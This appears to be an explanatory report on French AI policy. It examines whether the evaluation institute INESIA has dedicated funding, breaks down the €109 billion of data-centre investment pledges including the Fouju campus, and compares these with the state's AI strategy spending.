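The international network that France helped to found has dropped "safety" from its name. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which fits INESIA's technical remit rather well. One of the eleven projects is to strengthen France's place in the network. Depending on the network's plans, its members may share INESIA's work on systemic risks and agents. Their representatives consider testing agents a major challenge.

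Fabien Le Voyer of Inria argued at the time of the Paris summit that international discussion of evaluation helps countries understand the problems in the same way and, eventually, work within common frameworks. Taking part also lets each institute specialise and use the others' results, provided it trusts their methods. France has most to offer where it already has specialists, as with the datasets on cybersecurity, and few other members would run tests in French for it.

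Cooperation with Germany is more political. At their meeting in Bonn on 17 July 2026, the two governments said they wanted a European capacity to evaluate advanced models, so that evaluation would not be left only to private laboratories or foreign authorities. Alliancy traces the agreement to the 2019 Aachen treaty between the two countries and to a joint agenda on economic and technological sovereignty that their ministers adopted in 2025. The governments also intend to promote it in the European Union, NATO and the United Nations.

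The most practical part of the agreement is an intention to strengthen the expertise available to the Commission's AI Office. A French or German finding could have legal consequences there that neither institute could impose. But Alliancy notes that the declaration describes no operational projects or funding. The two institutes could start, for example, with matching sets of test questions in French and German, which would require only their own specialists' time. A joint test of a model under a confidentiality agreement would be harder to arrange because INESIA cannot sign such an agreement.

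## Does INESIA have money of its own?

INESIA had no published budget of its own when the government launched it in January 2025, and it still seems to have had none in December 2026. Its members pay for most of its work out of their ordinary budgets. In September 2026, Inria started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI. This makes "no dedicated funding" a less accurate description than it was at the launch, though it is debatable whether the programme's money counts as INESIA's.

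### A body without legal personality can still have a budget

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot open a bank account or receive a grant, but it could still have a budget. ANSSI and the CNIL have no legal personality either, and the state sets aside money and posts for both. The state is the legal person that pays the bills, and Parliament can vote it money for a particular activity.

The government could therefore have set aside money for INESIA without making it a new public body. For example, it could have reserved €3 million a year in the SGDSN's budget for joint evaluations, and the SGDSN could have paid LNE and Inria for their share under contract. Nothing in the accounts of the launch suggests that it did. In the Inria interview at the time, Fabien Le Voyer spoke of a "common strategy" but did not mention shared funds.

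Leaving INESIA without a budget was thus a separate decision from leaving it without a legal structure, or perhaps nobody made that decision at all. The government could still give it a budget without a new law on its status.

### Looking for INESIA in the state budget

The French Parliament votes on state spending by "mission", a group of programmes with a common purpose. Each programme is divided into actions, and the annexes to the finance bill explain what each action funds. A large or independent body usually has its own action, while smaller activities share one and may appear only in the explanatory text or not at all.

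The SGDSN belongs to the budget mission that covers the Prime Minister's services. The overview of that mission in the French government's 2026 annex, the *Projet annuel de performances*, describes the SGDSN's work. It lists ANSSI, Viginum and the operator of the state's classified computer systems as the services attached to the SGDSN, but not INESIA. The overview mentions AI as a new task for Arcom, the media regulator.

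The annex's table of contents lists a separate action for the CNIL and another for Arcom, each with a page showing the body's funding. INESIA has no such action. Nor is it among the four "operators" listed under the SGDSN's programme, which are public bodies that carry out state policy with some independence from government, such as the observatory on drugs and addiction. So INESIA did not have a budget line like the CNIL's. The action for coordinating security and defence could still include a smaller sum for it, as a few posts for AI evaluation would be easy to miss there.

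INESIA's staffing is as hard to determine as its funding. The Sénat opinion on the 2026 budget counts 18 new full-time posts for the SGDSN, while three other services under the Prime Minister lose 25 between them. The SGDSN was evidently a priority in a tight year, but it also works on cyberattacks, classified networks and foreign interference. If three of the new posts went to testing AI models, INESIA would gain real capacity, but the SGDSN total would not show it.

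The 2025 budget is less informative. The government presented that year's finance bill in October 2024, more than three months before it launched INESIA, so the institute is unlikely to appear in it.

The SGDSN's budget is also only one of several that could contain INESIA spending. The state finances the DGE through the economy ministry's budget, Inria mainly through the research budget, and France 2030 through its own investment budget. LNE earns part of its income from customers. A complete figure for INESIA would have to combine spending from all of these accounts, which is possible only if that spending has been recorded as INESIA's.

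The 2027 finance bill seems unlikely to give INESIA its own budget line. In *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, an article for the technology site Clubic, Boero (2026) found no article on AI in the 2027 finance bill, which the government presented on 1 October 2026, and no credit line labelled as AI. He could not clearly locate even the €655 million that the Prime Minister had promised for AI in June. If a plan of that size is this hard to find, the absence of an institute that may cost a few million euros would be weak evidence that nobody funds it.

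Boero also mentions a new authority dedicated to AI, called ARIANE. A shared subject is not enough to make ARIANE's money INESIA's.

The budget documents make a large, separate allocation for INESIA very unlikely, but they are much less informative about a small one.

### What did LNE mean by "supported by France2030"?

The best evidence that INESIA had some money from the start is a statement of 10 February 2025 by LNE, one of its members, that the institute was "supported by France2030". LNE was in a good position to know, but it mentioned the support only in passing, in a sentence about who inaugurated the institute and who leads it. It gives no recipient, funding decision or amount.

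France 2030 cannot have paid INESIA itself, but it may have paid one of INESIA's members for specific work. For example, it could have given LNE a contract to develop tests for language models, which would count as dedicated funding if the contract named INESIA's work as its purpose. Or LNE may only have meant that INESIA belongs to the national AI strategy, which gets much of its money from France 2030. In that case, the support would not include dedicated funding for INESIA.

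An announcement from June 2026 offers a clearer example of funding. The General Secretariat for Investment, the office under the Prime Minister that runs France 2030, joined Inria in launching a research programme on the environmental footprint of digital technology. Their press release, *France 2030 : lancement d'un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable* (2026), gives the programme's name, aims and €25 million budget, so readers can see who is funding what, even if the money will take years to arrive.

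The label is the more likely reading of LNE's phrase. LNE was presenting its own role in INESIA and would have had good reason to mention money it had just won for this work. LeMagIT's account of the roadmap a year later names the members responsible for several projects but mentions no France 2030 grant for any of them. This evidence is not conclusive, since journalists could have missed a small contract, and LNE had no obvious reason to mention France 2030 if the plan had nothing to do with INESIA.

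### The €13.5 million programme

The programme that Inria launched in September 2026 is much more substantial. According to LaLIST, it belongs both to France 2030 and to Inria's mission as a "programme agency" for digital technology, which means that Inria organises national research in its field as well as employing its own researchers. According to Alliancy, Bruno Sportisse says this role includes designing, steering and coordinating national digital strategies through programmes. Some of the €13.5 million could therefore go to universities or other public laboratories.

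LaLIST's notice does not list the partners or research themes, or say how long the programme will last, so its yearly budget is unknown. Spread over three years, €13.5 million would be €4.5 million a year, enough for 45 people at an assumed €100,000 each. Over five years, it would be €2.7 million a year, enough for 27 people. At the same assumed cost, the 50 to 60 permanent posts that Milo Rignell proposed for a French evaluation centre in 2024 would need €5 million to €6 million a year. The programme could add a lot to what Inria and its partners already do, but it could not by itself pay for the centre Rignell proposed.

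The total is also a maximum, and spending may take some time to approach it. In the second phase of the national AI strategy, most schemes started slowly and used little of their money. Boero found that France 2030 payments are due to fall in 2027. The fall won't necessarily affect a programme that has already begun, but it may leave less money for a successor.

The programme covers the same subject as INESIA but is only loosely connected to it. LaLIST gives the programme's full title as a scientific roadmap for "the evaluation and security" of AI, both words that also appear in the institute's name. Le Voyer had named such a programme among INESIA's missions. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau told Parliament that INESIA "contributes" to the programme, but this does not show that the programme funds INESIA. Specialists from ANSSI or LNE might, for example, suggest research topics while their own employers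 continue to pay them.

Dedicated funding has to name INESIA or its programme of work. There is a reasonable case that the €13.5 million qualifies, because the government set up INESIA partly to organise research on evaluation, and France 2030 is now paying for that research, including work by doctoral students. The INESIA member that was meant to lead the research is leading it.

The available evidence weighs against counting the programme's money as INESIA's own. LaLIST names Inria as the organisation launching the programme and does not mention INESIA. If the government dissolved INESIA, Inria could presumably keep the money and continue the research. PEReN and ANSSI might receive nothing from the programme. The money is for AI evaluation, but nothing yet shows that it is reserved for INESIA. A funding agreement that named the institute's roadmap, or gave its members a joint say over spending,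 would be evidence that it is.

Research money would in any case be a poor substitute for an operating budget. Programmes of this kind typically pay for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers on fixed-term contracts, who may need several years to produce a good new method. If a developer offered French testers three weeks with a new model before its release, they would need experienced staff who could drop other work immediately, a secure computer and a lawyer to read the confidentiality agreement.

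### Did the meetings of autumn 2026 change anything?

AI security moved up the French government's agenda in late 2026, giving the government several chances to strengthen INESIA. On 14 October Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. At these closed meetings, the President and senior ministers settle security policy, and the SGDSN, which jointly leads INESIA, provides the secretariat. *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026) presents the meeting as a sign of how important AI had become, but reports no decision on INESIA's money, posts or status. Defence councils are confidential, so the participants may have made such a decision without announcing it.

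The next occasion was a meeting on 9 November at the Élysée, the President's office. In advance, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) described it as distinct from other work under way. This is a reason not to expect too much about INESIA's budget from the meeting, since officials may have been discussing it elsewhere.

Macron wrote afterwards that he had brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and online, including heads of state and government, researchers and the leaders of the largest AI laboratories. According to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he said they had all made commitments on three priorities: improving independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and making developers accountable. He mentioned no money or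 staff positions for INESIA in his summary.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed a common text, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Élysée published it that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Libnanews reports that developers agreed to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would collect non-sensitive results. The Élysée's communiqué set no timetable or penalties.

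The leaders of two other countries suggested institutes that could help carry out these independent evaluations. Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, offered the expertise of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, and Sanae Takaichi of Japan cited that of her country's institute. INESIA does not appear in Libnanews' account, but the report is short, so the omission may mean little, and Macron may have seen his own role as that of a host. The commitments would create work for INESIA if companies kept them, and it is unclear from the public accounts of the meeting who in France would pay for it.

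Ten days later, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu met five ministers and the heads of the SGDSN and ANSSI at the SGDSN to discuss cyberattacks. Alliancy's *Menace cyber “grave et inédite”* reports that Lecornu wanted ministries to put protecting their computer systems ahead of new digital services, even if that delayed some new applications. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, explained how the government would use the €200 million from France 2030 that it had announced in April. The money would pay for research and for using AI to detect attacks, simulate them to find weaknesses, and respond to them.

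The €200 million is not dedicated funding for INESIA, though it involves France 2030, AI, security and the SGDSN. A hospital that uses AI to spot an intruder on its network wants to protect the network, while INESIA's members want to know whether the AI itself is reliable and what an attacker could do with it. The two aims can overlap, because a team that simulates attacks with an AI agent learns something about what the agent can do, and ANSSI could use those lessons in SEPIA. Alliancy adds that the press conference produced no new announcements.

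More staff for ANSSI would at least make it easier for the agency to lend people to INESIA. But La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reported on 3 December that the government was struggling to strengthen the state's cyber services and was creating posts only a few at a time, despite Lecornu's ambitions and a year of high-profile intrusions. ANSSI will probably give new recruits other work before assigning them to joint tests of language models.

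INESIA's status does not seem to have changed during the autumn either. Sportisse still spoke of Inria's participation in INESIA, which suggests it remained a joint effort by its members.

### The staff time that no budget shows

Most of INESIA's resources are therefore in-kind contributions, above all the working time of its members' staff. Suppose, for illustration, that the four members together assign the equivalent of 20 full-time staff to INESIA's projects, and that each costs €100,000 a year including social contributions and overheads. The work would cost €2 million a year, or €4 million over the two years of the roadmap, and none of it would appear under INESIA's name. If a quarter of these people worked at ANSSI, they would cost €500,000 a year. The Sénat opinion puts staff costs in the programme that includes the SGDSN at €319.9 million for 2026, so INESIA's share would be about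 0.16% of the total, too small to notice in the budget.

The state's staff count shows how much people work for their employer, but not what they work on. The annex to the finance bill measures posts by time worked, so a person on an 80% contract counts as 0.8 of a post over a full year and 0.2 over three months. The 20 posts could therefore be 20 specialists who work only on INESIA, or 80 people who each give it a quarter of their time. The cost would be the same, but the 80 would probably find it much harder to meet a deadline.

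It is also unclear which work to count. ANSSI needs to understand attacks on AI assistants anyway to advise ministries, so some of its work on SEPIA may cost it almost nothing extra. Equipment is similarly hard to count. If LNE bought a €200,000 server for its paying customers and ran INESIA's tests on it at night, an accountant could justify charging INESIA for half the server or only for the electricity.

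The members could solve much of this by recording the hours their staff spend on INESIA's projects, as participants in some European research projects do, and publishing them in a short table each year. This would take everyone a little time and show which members contribute least, so some may not want to do it. Until they publish such data, any figure for INESIA's real cost, including the €2 million above, is a guess.

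### The answer in January 2025 and in December 2026

INESIA probably had no dedicated funding when the government launched it on 31 January 2025. The main reason for doubt is that LNE referred to France 2030 ten days later. INESIA did have resources at launch, because its four members already employed specialists.

In early December 2026, INESIA still had no known budget line, posts or accounts of its own, and no publicly reported decision from the autumn's meetings had given it any. But France 2030 was now supporting €13.5 million of research on AI evaluation through Inria, in an area that INESIA was meant to organise from the beginning. Whether that counts as INESIA's money depends on the terms of the funding agreement.

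## What was in the €109 billion, and how much of it is being built?

The €109 billion was the sum of about a dozen pledges, mostly for data centres, and one pledge from the United Arab Emirates made up almost half of it. By late 2026 the Emirati project, at Fouju, south-east of Paris, had land, an electricity contract and a permit, but its first computers were not due to run before 2028. Most of the other companies had found sites. Neither the government nor the investors seem to have published how much has been spent so far.

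### Where the sum comes from

The fullest breakdown is in Business France's *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), a brochure from the agency that promotes the country to foreign investors. It has 14 entries under the heading of "more than €109 billion", 12 of them with amounts. The table uses those amounts and adds the lower estimate for the Emirati campus, from Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*. It also adds Bpifrance, which SiliconANGLE included in its breakdown but which has no entry in the brochure.

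| Investor | Amount | Purpose | Period | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, with French partners | €30–50 billion | AI campus of 1 gigawatt (GW) | None for the total | Mainly foreign state |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion | Up to €15 billion for data centres, €5 billion for related infrastructure | Capacity target for 2030 | Private |
| Fluidstack (UK) | €10 billion at first | Supercomputer of up to 1 GW | Launch in 2026 | Private |
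| Amazon (US) | €6 billion | Cloud infrastructure | To 2031 | Private |
| Digital Realty (US) | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and Marseille | From 2020 | Private |
| Apollo (US) | Up to €5 billion | Finance for energy projects | None | Private |
| Evroc (Sweden) | Up to €4 billion | Data centre at Mougins, on the Riviera | Completion in 2025 | Private |
| Prologis (US) | Over €3.5 billion | Data centres near Paris | Delivery in 2030 | Private |
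| Iliad (France) | Over €3 billion | Data centres, chips and research | None | Private |
| Equinix (US) | Over €0.6 billion | Data centres | None | Private |
| Telehouse (Japan) | €0.4 billion | Space for up to 25,000 AI chips | By 2026 | Private |
| Sesterce (France) | €0.4 billion | Data centre in the Drôme, in the south-east | None for this phase | Private |
| Mistral and Eclairion (France) | No amount | A computing cluster and a second data-centre site | Mistral: summer 2025 | Private |
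| Bpifrance (France) | €10 billion | AI investment | None | French public |

The government did not show how it added up the €109 billion. Without Bpifrance, the amounts total €108.9 billion if each is counted at its highest value. Some amounts, such as Iliad's, are minimums, so the true total could plausibly be slightly above €109 billion.

The total therefore seems to include the Emirati pledge at its maximum of €50 billion, or about 46% of the €109 billion. If the Emirati investment were €30 billion, the total would fall to €89 billion and the Emirati share to about a third. Both calculations assume that every other investor spends the full amount it pledged.

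It is less clear where Bpifrance's €10 billion fits. Adding it to the official list would bring the total to about €119 billion, a figure nobody announced. The money may already be included in the Emirati entry, since Bpifrance is a partner in that campus and the brochure describes a Franco-Emirati consortium. Or some journalists may have used a different list, with €40 billion from the Emirates and €10 billion from Bpifrance, which would also total €109 billion. The brochure supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

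The word "private" is also doubtful for much of the money. Macron used it at the summit, and Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* (2025) repeated it. But the Emirati pledge came from a framework agreement that two presidents announced, and the lead investor is MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Only about €59 billion is private in the ordinary sense. The other €50 billion is a mixture that includes French public money through Bpifrance.

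The government had never announced investment on this scale. According to France Diplomatie (2025), the investment announced at Choose France, the government's annual summit for foreign investors, totalled €46.9 billion across all sectors from 2018 to 2024. The Emirati pledge alone was larger than that.

### Older plans and loose promises

Some of the money was not new. Digital Realty's entry covers over €5 billion for data centres it had been building since 2020, plus "potentially" up to €1 billion more. Amazon had announced €1.2 billion of its €6 billion in May 2024. The brochure mentions €630 million of additional investment by Equinix alongside a €750 million plan from 2022, but *FACTBOX-Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit* (Stargardter, 2025) describes the €630 million as part of the older plan. Iliad was raising an existing programme to €3 billion,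 but the brochure does not give the programme's previous size.

At least €6.2 billion, or about 6% of the total, therefore predates the summit. If all of Amazon's and Equinix's money does too, the figure rises to €11.6 billion, or about 11%, not counting anything from Iliad. So most of the €109 billion had not been announced before.

A bigger problem is that much of the money was not firmly committed. Five pledges were for "up to" a stated amount: €50 billion from the Emirates, €15 billion from Brookfield, €5 billion from Apollo, €4 billion from Evroc and €1 billion from Digital Realty. These add up to €75 billion, more than two-thirds of the total, and the investors could spend much less without breaking their word. Fluidstack's €10 billion rested on a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that usually binds neither side. According to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms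 with its nuclear electricity*, two French ministers signed it with the company's president.

The list may also count some money twice. Apollo, a financier, offered to fund energy projects rather than build data centres. If it paid for a power supply that Brookfield had already included in its €20 billion, the same spending would appear under both names. The same could happen if a cloud company such as Fluidstack rented a building that another investor on the list had put up. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the government published nothing to show that it had checked.

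### From a pledge to a working data centre

An investor that has made a pledge first needs a large site close to a high-voltage line, where the local council is willing to host the project. The investor can often reserve the land before buying it, so a secured site is a sign of serious interest but may have cost very little.

The site then needs electricity, which is often the slowest step. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, must check whether its lines can carry the extra load, and builders must put up a substation to lower the voltage to a level the site can use. Révolution Énergétique's *Un raccordement électrique express pour le mégaprojet de Campus IA français* compares the maximum power planned at Fouju, 1,400 megawatts (MW), to the output of a nuclear reactor.

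The permit process can run at the same time. For a large project, an environmental authority gives an opinion, residents comment in a public inquiry, and the prefect, who represents the state locally, makes a decision that opponents can challenge. Meanwhile, the developer has to raise the money, typically by borrowing against contracts with future customers. Lenders are much more willing to finance a building if an AI company has already agreed to rent it.

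Construction comes next, and then developers buy the chips. They have good reason to buy chips late, because a chip that sits in a warehouse for two years loses much of its value.

Comparing the pledges gives an idea of how much the chips cost. Prologis, a property company, plans to spend about €9 million per megawatt of capacity. Evroc, which wants to install up to 50,000 AI chips, plans to spend up to €42 million per megawatt, and the €50 billion usually quoted for Fouju works out at about €36 million per megawatt. The most likely explanation for the fourfold difference is that Prologis counted land, buildings and power, while the others also counted chips. If so, the €109 billion would combine pledges that cover different costs, and it would leave out whatever Prologis's tenants spend on equipment.

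Most of the money is spent at the end, so an investor could be exactly on schedule after two years and have spent only a small share of its pledge. Neither low spending in 2026 nor a long list of secured sites would show whether the pledges will be met.

### What the government counted after a year

The government's main figures on the projects' progress are in a press release of 30 January, *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), from the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique. It covers 13 companies that had announced projects at the AI summit or at two Choose France events, and states that more than 75% of them had secured a site or were in the process of securing one. The state had identified 63 suitable sites by then, and developers had secured 26 of them.

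Clubic (2026) reported the government's full review on 10 February, the first anniversary of the summit, and said that more than 75% of the companies had already found their site. The difference from the press release is small but matters, because a company that is still negotiating for land may not get it. By June, 11 of the 13 had secured at least one site, according to Choose France's *9e édition du Sommet* (2026), the dossier for that year's investor summit. The dossier does not name the other two.

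A percentage of companies is a poor measure of investment because it counts Sesterce, with €400 million, the same as the Emirati consortium, with €50 billion. If the two missing companies were small, almost all of the investment would have a site, but if one were Fluidstack, €10 billion would not.

According to the January press release, developers were seeking 28.6 GW of power and had secured both a site and a connection commitment for 5.8 GW, about a fifth of the total. The rest is unlikely to be built in full. Data centres drawing 28.6 GW around the clock would use about 250 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times France's net electricity exports of 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. The 5.8 GW already secured would use more than half of that surplus.

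The 5.8 GW covers everyone with a data-centre project in France, so it doesn't measure progress on the €109 billion either. By then the state's task force was helping 52 companies, four times as many as the 13. Some of the capacity may also be older than the summit, since Business France's brochure mentions 5 GW of data centres already going through the connection process in February 2025. The two figures may be defined differently, but the summit probably isn't responsible for all 5.8 GW.

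The June dossier gives the secured power as 6 GW in two places and 15 GW in another, with no breakdown for either figure. Two of the three passages refer to the end of 2025. The 6 GW figure fits the January press release, so 15 GW looks like a mistake or a count of something else.

### Fouju

The Emirati campus is worth following because it is large and further along than most of the other projects. MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia are backing the project, called Campus IA, and plan to build eleven data centres on 90 hectares of farmland beside a village of about 650 people.

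In January 2026 the consortium signed a contract with RTE to connect the campus to the grid, with 240 MW due by the end of 2027, 700 MW before the end of 2029, and possibly up to 1,400 MW later. The brochure advertised 1 GW, so even if everything goes to plan, the campus will be below that capacity at the end of the decade.

In June the consortium hired the construction group Eiffage as its main builder for the shared infrastructure at Fouju, including the substation and roads. Boursorama's *Eiffage obtient un contrat de 120 millions d'euros* puts the contract at more than €120 million. This is the firmest spending commitment at Fouju whose value is public, and it is about 0.24% of €50 billion.

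The project also has a customer, Mistral, which has secured 96 MW that could grow to 200 MW, according to ChannelNews' *Campus AI double son objectif de capacité en France à 3 GW*. Mistral expects to use it from early 2028 to train and run its models. That would take up 40% of the first stage of electricity. Having a customer makes the project more credible to lenders, but Mistral is also one of the partners, so its decision to rent space is weaker evidence of demand than an outside company's would be.

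The €50 billion is the cost of the whole campus at its largest, and the first stage will cost far less. ChannelNews reports that a second site, which the government put at €7.5 billion, would double the initial investment, implying that the partners are putting roughly €7.5 billion into the start of Fouju. A cruder estimate based on power capacity is similar. The first stage's 240 MW is about 17% of the full campus's 1,400 MW, and the same share of €50 billion is about €8.6 billion. So the part of the Emirati pledge with a near-term schedule is probably worth around €8 billion. The other €42 billion or so depends on later decisions, which the partners will presumably make when they know how much computing Mistral and others want to buy.

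The government's June dossier describes the campus as under construction, but Lautier reports in *Nvidia et Mistral veulent un datacenter IA géant en Seine-et-Marne* that the prefect did not approve it until 29 July, after the contract. The government may have meant preparatory work.

Many residents and environmental groups object. In AFP's *En Seine-et-Marne, un gigantesque projet de centre de données suscite convoitise*, the local branch of France Nature Environnement, a federation of environmental associations, questions the economic benefit and points to pollution from 613 backup generators. One of its directors said the group accepted that France needs data centres, but "not monsters like this one". Opponents also complain that the public consultation lasted only a month, and Lautier says a petition has 50,000 signatures. The regional environmental authority called the project's scale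 "extraordinary", as translated in Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*.

The village could use the money from the campus. Its annual budget is €650,000, nearly all of which goes on running costs, and the mayor expects the campus to bring in millions of euros a year. The developers also promise 300 to 500 direct jobs. At the national level, the case for the campus is partly environmental. A working group set up by the government, the Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages (2026), found that more than half of the electricity behind French digital activity is consumed abroad, mostly in countries whose power is dirtier. Running French users' AI models on French nuclear power instead would produce lower emissions. This argument doesn't address neighbours' worries about generators and farmland, or the concern that the new data centres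 will add to demand instead of replacing foreign ones.

The dispute had led to six formal challenges against the campus by 23 October 2026, according to Blot's *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*. A challenge does not normally stop construction in France unless a judge suspends the permit, but it can make lenders wait. A one-year delay would push the first computing into 2029.

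### The other large projects

Fouju is one of five sites with a "fast track" to the grid, and the other four give a fair idea of which companies are going ahead with projects. OpCore, Iliad's data-centre business, is converting a former power station at Montereau, also south-east of Paris. Clubic gives the cost as €4 billion, more than Iliad's entire pledge, so OpCore's other shareholder, the investment firm InfraVia, is presumably paying for part of it. Brookfield has the site at Escaudain in the north, through its company Data4, as well as a large project near Cambrai. SoftBank, a Japanese group that was not on the 2025 list, includes the remaining two sites, at Le Bosquel and the port of Dunkirk, in its plans.

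This leaves Fluidstack without a fast-track site. Its supercomputer was to reach 1 GW and launch in 2026, but even Fouju, which has the first fast-track contract, is due to get its first 240 MW only at the end of 2027. Fluidstack may have a smaller first phase elsewhere or rent space from another developer. Of the large pledges, its €10 billion has the least public evidence of progress.

Digital Realty, by contrast, has certainly spent a good deal of the money in its pledge. It told an Assemblée nationale inquiry in 2026 that it was running 17 data centres in France, 13 around Paris and four in Marseille. Its pledge describes a portfolio of more than 25, so it has more to build. Much of the spending took place before the summit, so the announcement probably had less influence on this part of the €109 billion, the best documented, than on any other.

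The smaller projects are hard to track because the government's updates cover the companies as a group rather than each item on the 2025 list. Mistral's cluster and Evroc's data centre were due in 2025, and Telehouse's sites in 2026. The government could answer most of the questions about delivery with a one-page table showing how much of each pledge has been contracted and spent. The task force that helps these companies presumably has much of this information already.

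### The pledges of June 2026

On 1 June 2026 the government announced another €93 billion at the Choose France summit, from 71 projects in all sectors. SoftBank accounts for about half. It plans to invest an initial €45 billion in 3.1 GW of data centres in northern France by 2031, and up to €75 billion if it goes on to build 5 GW across the country.

Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* shows that Brookfield was raising its total from the €20 billion of February 2025 to €30 billion. Only €10 billion was new, so adding €30 billion to the €109 billion would count the first €20 billion twice. The government seems to have avoided this mistake, because with Brookfield at €30 billion and SoftBank at €45 billion, the large projects that Reuters lists would exceed €93 billion by themselves.

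Adding SoftBank's first phase and Brookfield's increase to the 2025 total gives €164 billion. Four more AI infrastructure projects could bring this to about €188 billion:

- Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, plans to spend over €8 billion on a former tyre factory at Béthune.
- MGX and Bpifrance plan a second campus, at about €7.5 billion.
- Verne, a data-centre company, and the investment firm Ardian plan to spend up to €5 billion near Paris.
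- Phoenix Group, from the Emirates, may invest up to €4 billion, though its first phase near Lyon is worth just over €100 million.

If MGX's second campus is part of the original Emirati pledge, the sum is closer to €181 billion. ChannelNews found no timetable for that campus.

These pledges are evidence that investors still wanted to build in France 16 months after the summit, and Brookfield would hardly have added €10 billion if its first projects had gone badly. But they don't show that the original pledges have been kept, and in May 2026 the government's working group was still writing of the need to turn the €109 billion into real projects. A larger total can even make delivery harder to follow, since the headline figure would still rise if SoftBank built everything it has promised and Fluidstack built nothing.

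### What the state supplied

The government's main contribution was to save investors time. Under the fast track, which the energy regulator approved in spring 2025, RTE picks sites where its 400-kilovolt lines can supply a very large new customer and connects them in three or four years. The five sites start with 3.8 GW in total, with 1 GW at Le Bosquel and 0.7 GW at each of the others. For a company choosing between France and another country, getting power two years earlier could easily be worth more than a subsidy.

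The state also offered 35 data-centre sites in February 2025, four of them provided by the state-owned electricity company EDF. A year later it had identified 63. The DGE's task force for data-centre investors was working with 56 companies by June 2026.

Parliament then changed the law, and since the spring of 2026 the government has been able to declare a large data centre a project of major national interest. The state can then amend the local planning rules itself, issue the building permit with the municipality's agreement and give the project priority on the grid. In its brochure, the government had also proposed to remove data centres from the remit of the national commission for public debate and to eliminate one level of court appeal, which it expected to save 9 to 18 months. These measures make building faster, but they also give people like the residents of Fouju fewer chances to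 be heard, which may increase hostility to the next site.

Some of the help costs public money even though it is not a grant. The brochure lists a tax reduction of €10.50 per megawatt-hour of electricity for large data centres, subject to conditions, and a discount on grid fees of €5.70 per megawatt-hour for some of them. A 240 MW campus that ran at full power all year and qualified for both would save about €34 million a year, and a 700 MW campus about €99 million. In practice data centres run below full power, so the savings would be somewhat smaller. The brochure presents both as incentives for heavy users of electricity, so they are not specific to AI.

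Bpifrance's stake in Campus IA is the clearest case of the state investing capital. Unlike a grant, the stake could earn a return, and its size is not public. The state is also paying for its own supercomputer, Alice Recoque, which is not on the list of pledges.

None of the 14 entries in the brochure mentions testing AI models or studying their risks, and neither do the AI infrastructure projects announced in June 2026. The brochure includes INESIA in a chapter on national strategy but gives no amount for it. The omission is not very surprising, because most of these investors put up buildings and rent them out, so they have little reason to test language models. Mistral is an exception because it develops models, and so is Iliad, whose pledge includes research at Kyutai, the AI laboratory it co-founded.

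The government could still have offered fast-track connections, which are scarce and valuable, on condition that each campus set aside a little computing time for public testers. Even 1% of Mistral's 96 MW at Fouju would be almost a megawatt, enough to run several hundred AI chips. Nothing in the government's accounts of the fast track suggests that it set such a condition.

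## How does spending on AI evaluation compare with the state's own AI spending?

INESIA is a public institute, so it competes for funding with the state's other AI projects more than with private data centres. The state committed about €1.3 billion to the first phase of its national AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, and set aside about €1.1 billion for the second, from 2023 to 2025. The second amount includes €36 million for creating INESIA, none of which the government had committed by mid-2025.

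### What the money was for

These figures come from the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), which audits both phases. It distinguishes between money the state has programmed (reserved for a purpose), committed (promised to a recipient) and paid (handed over as the work goes ahead).

The government programmed €1.53 billion for the first phase but committed €1.27 billion, and the split between areas also changed. Research received €588 million, about a third more than planned, while defence and security received €366 million and public administration and data received €204 million. Support for the wider economy fell from a planned €390 million to €114 million, and none of the €128 million planned for higher education outside doctorates was committed.

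The second phase also shrank. In November 2021 the government announced €1.5 billion of state money for it, but later cut this by about a third and moved some of the rest to generative AI, which it had not expected to be a priority before ChatGPT. The Cour des comptes put the final amount at €1,055 million, all of it from France 2030. About two-thirds was for research and higher education, including €360 million for nine university AI clusters and €200 million for training. The state set aside €136 million for generative AI and computing, €221 million for a group of projects on embedded, energy-efficient and trustworthy AI, and only €10 million for helping companies adopt AI. By 30 June 2025 it had committed €830 million and paid €289 million, a little over a quarter of the planned total.

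The strategy covers only part of what the state spends on AI. The auditors cite an estimate that all the AI commitments in France 2030 totalled €3.4 billion by the end of 2024. They also mention Asgard, a classified military supercomputer that cost €600 million, and €10 billion in support that Bpifrance is to provide to AI companies by 2029. Bpifrance expects to own shares in return for much of its money, so this support differs from a research grant. It could still fairly be counted as public money for AI, which would make spending on evaluation look smaller by comparison.

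### What the auditors could not trace

The first phase was hard to audit because the government used existing budgets in order to start quickly. The money came from ministries, two generations of investment programmes, an innovation fund, a fund for modernising the administration and a skills plan. If a ministry paid for a data project that used some AI, officials had to decide afterwards how much of it to count. The Cour des comptes reports that the administrations in charge had great difficulty reconstructing consistent figures, and it describes its own table for those years as approximate.

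The auditors had even less success in measuring private co-financing for the first phase. The government had announced varying amounts without a rigorous method, and the auditors could not establish any reliable figure. This is a reason for some caution about the €109 billion, another total of private investment that the government announced without publishing its calculation.

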